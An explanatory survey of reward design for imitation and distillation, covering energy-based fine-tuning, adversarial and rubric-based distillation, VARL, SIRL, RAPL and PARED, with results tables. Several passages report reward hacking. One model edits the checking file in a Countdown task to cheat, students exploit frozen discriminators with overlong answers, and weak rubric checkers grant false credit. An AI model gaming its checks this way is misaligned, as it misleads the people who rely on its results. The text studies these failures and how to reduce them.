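Embeddings can be used to compare texts that use different words. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. Their reward is based on the cosine similarity s between the embeddings of the model's text and the example. The reward is zero if s is at or below a threshold τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if it is above.

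The encoder was trained to give a Chinese sentence and its Tibetan translation similar embeddings, so a response mixing the two languages could score well. To discourage this, the reward includes a check on the script. The total reward is 1.5 times the similarity reward, plus 1 if the text is all in the right language.

The reward adds the language check to the similarity reward, so the check is not the hard constraint that Zhang and colleagues describe. A mixed-language text with perfect similarity earns 1.5, the same as a text in the right language with a similarity reward of one third. The weights therefore determine how much meaning is worth giving up to stay in one language. Multiplying the two parts would have made the check a hard constraint.

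The headlines shared fewer phrases with the examples than a fine-tuned model's headlines did, but language models acting as judges preferred them, with a win rate 16.1% higher. The translation model also kept more of its existing ability, scoring 5.15 points higher than the fine-tuned one on a Chinese reading comprehension test. This supports the idea that forcing a model to copy exact wording can damage skills unrelated to the new task.

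### Energy-based fine-tuning

A reward that compares each response separately with an example has another weakness: it favours whatever single response scores best, even if the demonstrators answered in several ways. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, avoid this by returning to Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching feature averages. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, takes the features from inside a language model. It aims to minimise

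L = E_c ‖E_p[φ(c, y)] − E_q[φ(c, y)]‖²

where c is the text so far, y is a continuation, and φ is the feature map. E_p averages over the imitator's continuations, E_q over the demonstrator's, and E_c over contexts. Abbeel and Ng matched one set of averages for a whole task. Here the averages have to match in every context.

The feature map is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. It processes the context and the continuation, and the method records its internal activity a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers. The researchers expected the early layers to reflect small details of the text and the middle ones its meaning and structure. They left out the last layers, which mostly help predict the next token.

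A data set usually contains only one continuation y* for each context, so the demonstrator's average is unknown, but the imitator can still be trained to match it. If m is the imitator's average, the expected value of ‖m − φ(c, y*)‖² equals the squared distance from m to the demonstrator's average plus the variance of the demonstrator's features. The variance doesn't depend on the imitator, so training against single examples moves m toward the demonstrator's average in expectation.

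The reward for one continuation y is

r(y) = 2φ(y)·φ(y*) − 2φ(y)·E_p[φ(y′)]

leaving out c for brevity. The first part, the alignment term, is high when y resembles the example. The second, the diversity term, subtracts the resemblance between y and the imitator's other continuations y′, so a kind of response earns less as it becomes more common.

Suppose that 60% of doctors answer a question by recommending rest and 40% by recommending exercise, and that the features are (1, 0) for rest and (0, 1) for exercise. Let s be the share of the model's responses that recommend rest. Averaged over the examples, the reward is 1.2 − 2s for rest and 0.8 − 2(1 − s) for exercise. The two are equal when s is 0.6, so training converges to the doctors' proportions. With the alignment term alone, the reward for rest would always be higher, and the model would never recommend exercise.

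Jelassi and colleagues also let the designer multiply the diversity term by a number α below 1, which makes responses closer to the examples but less varied. In this example, the share settles at 0.5 + 0.1/α, up to a maximum of 100%.

| α | Responses that recommend rest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 90% |
| 0.2 or less | 100% |

The setting determines how far the model exaggerates the majority view. A patient might prefer a consistent answer, while a medical student might need to know that doctors disagree.

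### Which directions count

Before comparing features, the method whitens them, which means rescaling the embedding so that no direction dominates. It samples n continuations of the same context, computes

Σ = (1/n) Σⱼ φ(yⱼ) φ(yⱼ)ᵀ

and multiplies every feature vector by the inverse square root of this matrix. Each direction is thereby divided by its typical size in the model's own responses. Suppose the typical size is 10 along a direction that reflects length and 0.1 along one that reflects the dose. Before whitening, a difference of 1 in the length direction adds a hundred times as much to the loss as a difference of 0.1 in the dose direction. Afterwards, the dose difference adds a hundred times as much as the length difference.

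This resembles dividing by standard deviations in the cup example, except that the scale comes from the imitator's behaviour instead of the demonstrator's. It helps if the small directions matter, as the dose does, but it would amplify a trivial quirk just as much.

Whitening also removes some directions entirely. A set of n responses sampled from the model can span at most n of the embedding's thousands of directions, and the method gives the rest a weight of zero. If the doctor's answer warned about an allergy, and the warning showed up only in a direction outside that span, the comparison would miss it. Jelassi and colleagues noticed that whitening shrinks the example's features in this way and weakens the alignment term. They scale that term back up, which restores its size but not the missing directions.

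They whiten the features for technical reasons. Whitening keeps correlated features from dominating, and when the imitator is already close to the demonstrator, the whitened loss behaves approximately like KL divergence. In tests on programming problems, the two changes that hurt performance most were removing whitening and averaging the features over all tokens instead of using those at the last one. Giving the feature network random weights did only modest harm, and using a network several times larger made little difference. The choice of which feature directions count therefore mattered more than how much the network had learned about language.

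### Better log loss without training on it

The researchers compared the method with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning on a checkable reward, which a model earns only if its program passes all the tests. The table gives the best results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 programming questions and answers. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Training | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 16 attempts | Log loss on new examples | Feature-matching loss |
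|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| reward for passing tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Models trained with energy-based fine-tuning solved slightly more problems than models trained on the tests themselves, even though energy-based fine-tuning never runs a program. When the models had some supervised fine-tuning beforehand, training on the tests did better on two other measures. A single random attempt succeeded 52.9% of the time on average, against 51.0% for energy-based fine-tuning, and at least one of four attempts succeeded 66.2% of the time, against 65.9%.

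The most surprising result is that the model trained to match features had a lower log loss on new examples than the fine-tuned model, even though supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss directly. Most of the feature-matching runs included a little log loss in training, but feature matching beat fine-tuning even without it. A perfect copy is the optimum for both log loss and a sufficiently detailed feature-matching loss, so in theory training on either should produce one. With limited data and a small model, the measure used in training determined how close the model got, even when it was judged by the other measure.

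The models also failed in different ways. When asked to count how often one string occurs in another, including overlaps, the fine-tuned model wrote plausible code that missed the overlaps. The model trained on tests wrote programs that called functions it had never defined. In programming languages that weren't in the training data, fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 50.6% to 46.5%, while energy-based fine-tuning raised it to 52.4%.

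The method also works where no program can check the result. After training on raw code from GitHub, the model solved 54.8% of problems, compared with 50.4% after fine-tuning. In translation, the comparison method used BLEU as its reward. With some fine-tuning beforehand, it got the highest BLEU score of any method (0.195 against 0.185). But it scored lower than energy-based fine-tuning on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality (0.724 against 0.734), and some of its translations started well and then drifted into lists of labels in other languages.

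These experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters and compared continuations only eight tokens long. The improvement in feature matching held for longer texts, but a difference that appears only over a whole essay, such as a contradiction between its beginning and end, might not affect the reward.

### Learning to pass for the teacher

Instead of fixing the features in advance, developers can train a discriminator to find the differences, as GAIL does for robots. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, do this for distillation from a teacher whose probabilities are secret. Their method, generative adversarial distillation, trains a discriminator D to give the teacher's response to a prompt a higher score than the student's. Its loss is

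−log σ(D(teacher) − D(student)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The discriminator's loss is 0.69 when the teacher's and student's responses score equally, and 0.13 when the teacher's response scores 2 points higher. The student is trained with GRPO, using the discriminator's score for its response as the reward, while the discriminator continues to train on the student's latest responses.

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated their responses to real chatbot prompts. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, and 52.1 after adversarial training, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. People also preferred the adversarially trained students more than half the time in nearly all comparisons, and preferred the alternative less than 30% of the time.

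The fine-tuned student shared more short phrases with the teacher than the adversarially trained one did, but got lower ratings. Training with BLEU, which rewards such overlap, did succeed, but those models wrote their own responses and learned which were better, whereas fine-tuning trains a student to reproduce the teacher's text token by token. Overlap can be useful for ranking a student's responses even if it doesn't describe well what the student should become.

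In a small simulation, a student model that could produce only a single bell curve was trained to imitate a teacher with several peaks. Fine-tuning spread the student's curve across the peaks (mode-covering), while adversarial training concentrated it on one (mode-seeking). The researchers think the same happens with language models.

The discriminator has to keep learning. When Ye and colleagues trained it on one version of the student and then froze it, the next student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. A frozen discriminator has only learned to tell the teacher from one particular student. If that student's responses were too short, for instance, the discriminator could learn to favor longer responses without learning that a response can also be too long. With a discriminator that kept learning, training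 stayed stable for thousands of steps. The researchers still chose the final version of each student by its GPT-4o score only among versions whose responses had an acceptable length, so people still set part of the standard.

### Unlike what?

A discriminator measures how much a response resembles the teacher's compared with some other set of responses, and the choice of that set changes the measure. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal score for a response y is

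log [q(y)/n(y)] + a constant for each prompt

where q(y) is the teacher's probability for y and n(y) is its probability in the set of student responses used for comparison, called the negatives.

In their example, there are two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the current student does the reverse. If the negatives all come from the current student, A scores log 16, or 2.77, more than B. If half of them come instead from recent versions of the student that gave each response equally often, the gap is only 2.01. Mixing in these earlier responses makes the reward steadier because it depends less on the student's current behavior.

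Training the discriminator on old responses also keeps it from forgetting faults the student no longer shows. Suppose a student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. A discriminator trained only on the new responses could forget how to detect invented facts, and the student could then return to inventing them without an immediate penalty.

If n is the current student's distribution p, the student's average reward is −KL(p‖q), as in AIRL. With older responses in the mixture, the average becomes −KL(p‖q) + KL(p‖n), ignoring the constant. The second term rewards the student for moving away from its older responses. Mixing in older responses looks like a way to stabilise training, but it also changes the similarity measure.

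Ma and colleagues kept 4,096 recent comparisons and drew half of each batch from them. This beat ordinary adversarial distillation in all 24 combinations of two students, three judges and four sets of prompts, by an average of 1 to 2 percentage points for each student and judge. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once, compared with six times without the stored comparisons.

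*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses even simpler negatives. It collects one set of responses from the student before any training and never updates it. It then uses direct preference optimisation to train the student to favour the teacher's responses over these. This matched or beat adversarial distillation in 15 of 16 settings and trained ten times faster. Fixed negatives work here even though a frozen discriminator failed, probably because the student has no discriminator to exploit. It learns only from pairs of existing texts, so it can't earn a reward by finding a strange new response that an outdated network scores highly.

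### A critic that reasons

For a mathematical problem or a poem, the discriminator may need to reason to tell an expert's work from a model's. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a language model that reasons in words as the discriminator. Its method, RARO, uses one model in two roles. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it compares that answer with an expert's and either decides which one is the expert's or declares a tie.

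The critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer and a smaller reward for declaring a tie. The policy earns 1 for fooling the critic and also earns a reward for a tie. Without the tie option, a critic faced with two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy's reward would be random. The size of the critic's tie reward also sets how sure it must be before it should choose an answer. With a tie reward of 0.55, the best of the three values tested, the critic should choose only if it is more than 55% sure.

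The table gives results for Countdown (a puzzle in which four numbers have to make 24), a set of mathematical problems, and poems that GPT-5 compared with an expert's. The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters and the others had 7 billion.

| Training | Countdown solved | Mathematics solved | Poems preferred to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
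| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| reward for correct answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | not applicable |

Fine-tuning on the experts' answers made the model slightly worse at mathematics, while RARO made it much better with the same demonstrations. RARO's critic compares only final answers, without constraining how the policy reasons. On Countdown, the policy learned to try combinations and backtrack when a result was too high. Ignoring the reasoning helped here because the demonstrations contained none to copy. It would be a drawback if the experts' way of working mattered, or if someone needed to trust the model's explanation.

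In mathematics, RARO still performs much worse than training with a reward for correct answers. The critic may have to solve the problem itself to identify the correct answer, and if it can't, it can only judge by appearance. It is also unclear what makes a poem look like an expert's to the critic, and Cai and colleagues list a more interpretable reward as future work.

### Correct, and in the way a person would do it

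When a program can check the answer, a critic can concentrate on everything the check leaves out. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, call their version VARL and use the reward

R = (1 if the response passes the check, otherwise 0) × D(φ(y))

where D is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the response, and φ selects what it sees. A wrong response earns nothing, however human it looks.

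In an experiment on fixing bugs in competition programs, a reward for passing tests taught the model to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to make small changes that often didn't work. VARL raised the share of bugs fixed from 50% to 65%, about as much as the reward for passing tests did, with changes about as small as a human programmer's.

For stories, the check was a language model that compared each story with a human one. Training on this check alone produced an ominous tone in more than half the stories, compared with 10% of those written by people. VARL's stories stayed much closer to human stories in their variety. The share that a stronger judge preferred to the human story rose from 2% to 22%, slightly less than it did with the check alone.

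The choice of φ mattered a great deal for stories. When the discriminator was given the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated during training. The researchers then replaced each story with a short description of its plot, style and tone, which another language model wrote by following a prompt. Training became more stable and the stories improved. With this method, the prompt determines which differences count, so anything it leaves out, such as whether a story copies a published one, may drop out of the comparison.

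The third test used a version of Countdown in which the model could cheat by editing the file that checked its answer. When rewarded for passing that check, the model cheated more than 96% of the time, even when a KL penalty kept it close to the fine-tuned model. A cheating response uses mostly ordinary tokens, so it barely increases a penalty summed over tokens. With VARL, the model cheated 1% of the time, and the share of puzzles it really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

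One in ten demonstrations included cheating. An exact copy would have cheated just as often, so the low rate is better than the similarity measure requires. Cheating rose briefly during training and then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the model had written the response. For example, if the model cheats 90% of the time and the demonstrators 10%, a discriminator that considers only cheating gives a cheating response a 10% probability of being a demonstration, or 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9). The same reasoning suggests that VARL would offer little protection if the demonstrators cheated as often as the model. That protection also depends on φ, which here included the edited test file.

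How much human likeness counts also depends on how the discriminator's probability, D, is turned into a reward. With log D, a correct response that had a 10% chance of being human would earn −2.3, less than the 0 for a wrong one, so the model could do better by answering wrongly. Using D itself avoids this.

The other is the multiplication, which Damani and colleagues say makes correctness the main objective and removes the need for a weight. In the cheating test it worked better than adding the two parts. But the average reward is the share of responses that pass multiplied by the average human likeness of those responses. A model that passes 60% of the time with an average likeness of 0.8 earns 0.48, while one that passes 90% of the time with a likeness of 0.5 earns 0.45. Even without an explicit weight, the formula gives a higher reward to the model that is wrong four times as often. That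 may be a fair exchange for a short story, but most people would want the model that is correct more often to write software that controls a medical device.

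## From 2023: making the choice of measure visible

VARL's reward trades off correctness against human likeness at a rate that nobody had to state. Since 2023, researchers have tried to make such choices openly, either by asking people which behaviours are alike and fitting the measure to their answers, or by naming the features and showing how much each one counts.

### Which two are most alike?

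In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a robot that brings someone coffee. On some days the person wants it to carry a favourite mug low over the table, in case the mug slips. On others, steam from a hot meal confuses the robot's sensors, so the person wants the robot to keep well clear of the table. The person's wishes change, but the features they depend on, such as height above the table and distance from the laptop, stay the same. Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot learn the features first and each person's wishes afterwards.

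The user watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. An encoder φ turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and the distance d between two trajectories is the squared length of the difference between their lists. If the user picks a and b and leaves out c, the loss is

max(0, d(a, b) − d(a, c) + α) + max(0, d(a, b) − d(b, c) + α)

where α is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero when a and b are closer to each other than either is to c, by at least the margin. Time-contrastive networks use almost the same rule, but there the timing of two cameras determines which images belong together, and here a person does. Once the encoder is trained, a second network uses its output to learn one person's reward from ordinary questions about which of two trajectories they prefer.

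Learning everything from preferences may not be simpler when, for example, someone wants the mug high above the table and far from the laptop, and cares about both equally.

| Trajectory | Height above table | Distance from laptop | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A and C earn the same reward, so training a network on this person's preferences doesn't teach it to tell them apart. If the person later cares only about the laptop, the network has already discarded the difference that matters. If the person were asked which two are most alike, they would pick A and B, which keeps C separate.

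Bobu and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm near a table, a laptop and a person. The simulated user judged similarity by four features: height, whether the gripper stayed upright, and the distances from the laptop and the person. After 1,000 answers, the encoder predicted these features better than encoders trained on preferences or without human input, and rewards built on it were more accurate. Encoders with random weights often did better than those trained on preferences, perhaps because the preference-trained encoders had learned to rely on misleading correlations.

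The simulated user always picked the pair with the smallest distance across the four features, so the researchers had already decided how much a difference in height counts relative to a difference in tilt. Real users have to decide this themselves. In a study with only two features, height and distance from the laptop, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions. An encoder trained on their pooled answers predicted the features twice as well as a random encoder, and it worked about as well for a person whose answers the researchers had left out. But the benefit was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants struggled to trade off the two features, and some judged similarity differently depending on the camera angle.

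The difficulty with trade-offs is the cup problem again, except that the user is asked to make the judgment. The participants also didn't choose the features, since the researchers described both before asking anything. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they almost "engineered" what people paid attention to. Goodman would have expected people to need such guidance to answer the question.

### Learning what to look at

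Another method asks which videos the user likes and treats the answers as information about likeness. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, call it representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL). The user ranks three videos. If i is the best, j the next and k the worst, training adjusts an image encoder to raise

exp(−d(i, j)) / [exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))]

which moves the second-best video closer to the best one than the worst is. The distance d comes from optimal transport between the embedded frames. The same calculation then rewards the robot for matching a preferred demonstration.

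In one simulated task, an arm had to push two objects to a goal, and the simulated user wanted it to push them together. With 150 rankings, the arm trained with RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as one trained on the user's true reward. Arms trained using other embeddings with the same optimal-transport reward succeeded about 10% of the time at most, as did one trained using a network that predicted the reward directly from images after learning from the same 150 rankings. With fewer rankings, RAPL's success rate fell to about 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

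Maps of which parts of the image most affected the embedding suggest why. The tuning moved the most influence from the robot's gripper to the objects and the goal region. In the network that predicted the reward directly, the arm and the background still had a strong influence, and doubling the number of rankings shifted influence only slightly towards the objects. The tuned embedding also worked for a different make of arm, presumably because it depended less on the arm's appearance.

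In another test, the user wanted the robot to keep out of a forbidden zone. An embedding trained on the timing of 500 demonstrations gave high rewards to videos in which the robot crossed the zone, because the robot was getting closer to the goal. RAPL gave these videos low rewards.

All these rankings came from a simulated user. For *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), Tian, Wu and colleagues used a real robot arm and a real user, who wanted it to lift a cup by the handle, hold a bag of crisps by the edge and place a fork gently in a bowl. The arm had learned by cloning 100 demonstrations of each task, done in several ways, and it often crushed the crisps. The user ranked 20 sets of videos for each task, and the researchers used the resulting reward to generate 200 more rankings for direct preference optimisation. The table shows how often the user approved of the result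 in 15 trials.

| Training | Cup | Fork | Crisps |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloning only | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 100 rankings by hand | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| RAPL, 20 rankings by hand | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| direct reward prediction, 20 rankings | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| direct reward prediction, 60 rankings | 70% | 40% | 40% |

RAPL did about as well as a method that used five times as many hand-made rankings, except with the fork. Needing fewer rankings matters because collecting 200 for one task takes about a day. With so few trials, though, a difference of ten percentage points is only one or two attempts.

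RAPL redefines similarity so that a video is close to the best one if the user likes it nearly as much, even if the robot does something quite different in it. This suits one person with one fixed preference, but it loses the advantage of SIRL, whose features remain useful when the preference changes. The rankings also tune only the embedding. Because optimal transport ignores the order of frames, this tuning can't make the distance reflect a user's preference for a video over its reverse.

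### Whose answers count

SIRL's ten participants were aged 20 to 28, came from a university campus and mostly had a technical background. Pooling their answers saves each new user a lot of work, but it can leave out what matters to only a few. Suppose nine people in ten don't notice how fast a robot passes behind them, and the tenth is deaf and can't hear it coming. If the pooled encoder discards speed, the deaf person's later preferences can't restore it, because the reward network receives only what the encoder keeps. RAPL avoids this by learning its measure from the user's own answers, but the measure then reflects that user alone, even though the robot's behaviour may also affect a colleague or a child.

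Another option is to watch what people do instead of asking them to explain themselves, which saves them effort. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) describes people who customised a robot by browsing about a hundred sounds, head movements or videos. If a user explored certain options, training moves them closer together and the rest further away, and it pools the results across users. But someone may play two sounds because one seems pleasant and the other funny, and the method would treat those sounds as alike.

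People can't always name the features they use, which is a reason to ask about whole behaviours. *FARPLS* (2024), a system for collecting preferences about robots, had people compare 36 pairs of trajectories, then watch a recording of their own session and recall aloud how they had decided. This can produce a list of features, but if Medin and colleagues are right that the comparison itself helps determine what people attend to, a list drawn from one set of pairs may not fit another.

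### Eight named features

With a short list of named features, anyone can see what the measure covers. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, apply this idea to language models. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model assigns
- the answer's shares of five topics, which a statistical method finds by grouping words that tend to occur together
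- the answer's length in tokens, divided by 2,048

A discriminator then estimates the probability D that an answer is a demonstration:

D = σ(w·z + b)

Here z contains the eight numbers, their squares and the product of each pair, which makes 44 terms. The list w gives each term a coefficient, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The language model's reward is log D, and the discriminator is refitted as the model changes. Anyone can read the coefficients to see what raises the reward.

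This is close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. Wiliński and colleagues show that the discriminator can do no better than chance once the answers and the demonstrations have the same averages on all 44 terms, however else they differ.

They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, with a separate discriminator for each audience. Another language model then compared its answers with those of the original model. The table gives the share of comparisons won, leaving out ties.

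| Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| fine-tuning, then the two scores as reward | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| fine-tuning, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

PARED improved the fine-tuned model, whereas maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores made it worse. This suggests that the demonstrations contributed something beyond high scores. But with a model from the Gemma family, maximising the two scores after fine-tuning won 75.9% of comparisons, while PARED won 61.8%.

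Closer imitation may not explain the gain either. During PARED training, the distance between the fine-tuned model's answers and the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 on a measure that combines all eight features. Wiliński and colleagues caution that the judging model may favour certain styles or longer answers.

The list is also less transparent than it looks. The topics have no names, and what counts as "helpful" depends on the scoring model. Length is the only item a reader can check by counting. If the doctor's answer recommended 50 milligrams instead of 5, its length and topics would barely change, so the error would affect the reward only if it changed the helpfulness score.

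Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote all the main demonstrations, following instructions on how to answer adults or children. The discriminator partly learned to recognise GPT-5.1's writing. It ranked a demonstration above a different model's answer 87.5% of the time, but above a GPT-5.1 answer that didn't follow the instructions 67.6% of the time.

### A shortcut in plain view

The coefficients did reveal a problem in one experiment, where Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once and then froze it. For the adult audience, the coefficient was +2.57 for length and +2.75 for its square. Ignoring the terms that multiply length by other features, this formula sets no point at which an answer becomes too long. Lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies its odds of being classified as a demonstration by about ten.

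The fine-tuned model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532, and its win rate fell to 58.1%. By the end, the frozen discriminator ranked the model's answers above real demonstrations more than 90% of the time.

| Discriminator | Answer length at the end | Wins with length on the list | Wins without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| frozen | 1,480 tokens | 58.1% | 83.7% |
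| refitted during training | 648 tokens | 85.8% | 84.6% |

The lengths in the table come from the runs that included length on the list. Refitting worked because the discriminator soon began classifying very long answers as the model's. Removing length from the list worked almost as well, so a designer who read the coefficients could have fixed the problem before training.

The frozen discriminator in adversarial distillation failed in a similar way, but there was no such warning in its network. Even here, the coefficient for length alone can mislead. For the child audience, the effect of extra length also depends on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, because the product of helpfulness and length had a coefficient of −4.52 and the product of harmlessness and length had one of +4.32.

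### Criteria written by the teacher

A fixed list of eight features suits general advice better than mathematics, where each problem has its own ways to go wrong. Rubric-based distillation makes a new list for every question. In the version by Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, training goes as follows:

1. The teacher writes four answers to a question and the student writes eight.
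2. The teacher compares the two groups and writes 4 to 12 criteria that separate them, each with a weight from 1 to 5.
3. The teacher checks each student answer against the criteria, without seeing the other answers.
4. The student's reward is the total weight of the criteria it met, divided by the total weight of all of them.

One problem was to find when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the expression is always odd. The table shows the criteria and how two student answers did on them.

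| Criterion | Weight | Answer with an incomplete proof | Answer that guessed 337 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives an explicit final answer | 5 | yes | yes |
| notices that an odd number can't be a multiple of 2024 | 5 | no | no |
| factorises the expression correctly | 4 | yes | no |
| argues coherently | 5 | yes | no |
| makes no invented claims | 3 | yes | no |
| Reward | | 17/22 = 0.77 | 5/22 = 0.23 |

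When the teacher instead gave each answer a single overall score, the scores were 0.70 and 0.55. The criteria separate the answers much more clearly and show what the second one lacks.

With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, training with the rubrics raised a 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 24.2% to 65.0%. Training with an overall score from the same teacher raised it to 62.5%, and adversarial distillation raised it to 27.5%. In a separate comparison with an open teacher, training with the rubrics gave an average of 45.9% on four competitions, while training on the teacher's token probabilities gave 32.8%.

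Hong and colleagues also tested how well each reward separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The rubric scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 90% of the time. The probability the teacher assigned to the text did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. During training, the student's token choices first became more like the teacher's and then less like them, while its accuracy kept rising. Matching the teacher on the rubric's criteria thus came to conflict with matching it word for word.

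The list of criteria depends heavily on the examples behind it. When the teacher supplied one answer per question instead of four, the student's accuracy was 47.1%, lower than the 60.8% it reached with criteria written from the question alone. A list based on one answer can turn that answer's incidental choices, such as a proof by induction, into requirements that penalise other valid solutions. Several answers help show which choices are optional, but they don't remove a bias they all share, and Hong and colleagues warn that students may inherit the teacher's biases. People can read the criteria, but in this method no person writes or applies them.

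### Can a model game a list that everyone can read?

Hong and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of student answers scored highly without being substantively correct. They attribute this to a heavily weighted criterion in each rubric that checks whether the final answer is correct. But their printed instructions require only that the answer address the question in the required form, and the guess of 337 met that criterion. The low rate may have more to do with the subject, mathematics, in which a strong teacher can often spot a mistake.

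Open-ended questions are harder. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions, each with its own criteria, and then had three stronger models check the results. When a weak model did the checking during training, the reward rose steadily but much of the improvement was false. All three stronger models rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the weak checker newly marked as met early in training, and 65% later. With a strong checker, the share was 15 to 21% and didn't grow. The weak checker often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for a point the answer never stated.

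Better checking can't account for qualities that the criteria omit. Judges who used the criteria preferred the model trained with the strong checker, while judges who didn't use them preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because the criteria mostly reward an answer for including things. Recall had the same weakness when used as a reward for critiques.

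The way the criteria combine can also hide a judgment. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under the usual weighted average, an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones. Suppose the doctor's rubric gives the correct dose a weight of 5, and gives a weight of 2 to each of five other points: how often to take the drug, whether to take it with food, side effects, storage and missed doses. An answer with the wrong dose that covers everything else scores 10/15, or 0.67. One with the correct dose that covers only two of the other points scores 9/15, or 0.60. The dangerous answer scores higher even though every weight is visible and looks reasonable. Giving credit for a group of criteria only when an answer meets all of them would prevent this, but the designer has to know which criteria belong together.

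A visible list therefore makes exploitation easier to diagnose, though not necessarily harder to carry out. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects, which can't be done with a single overall score. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, much as PARED refits its discriminator, but aims to preserve what the original rubric was meant to require. If the original left out brevity, someone still has to notice and decide how much completeness to give up for a shorter answer.
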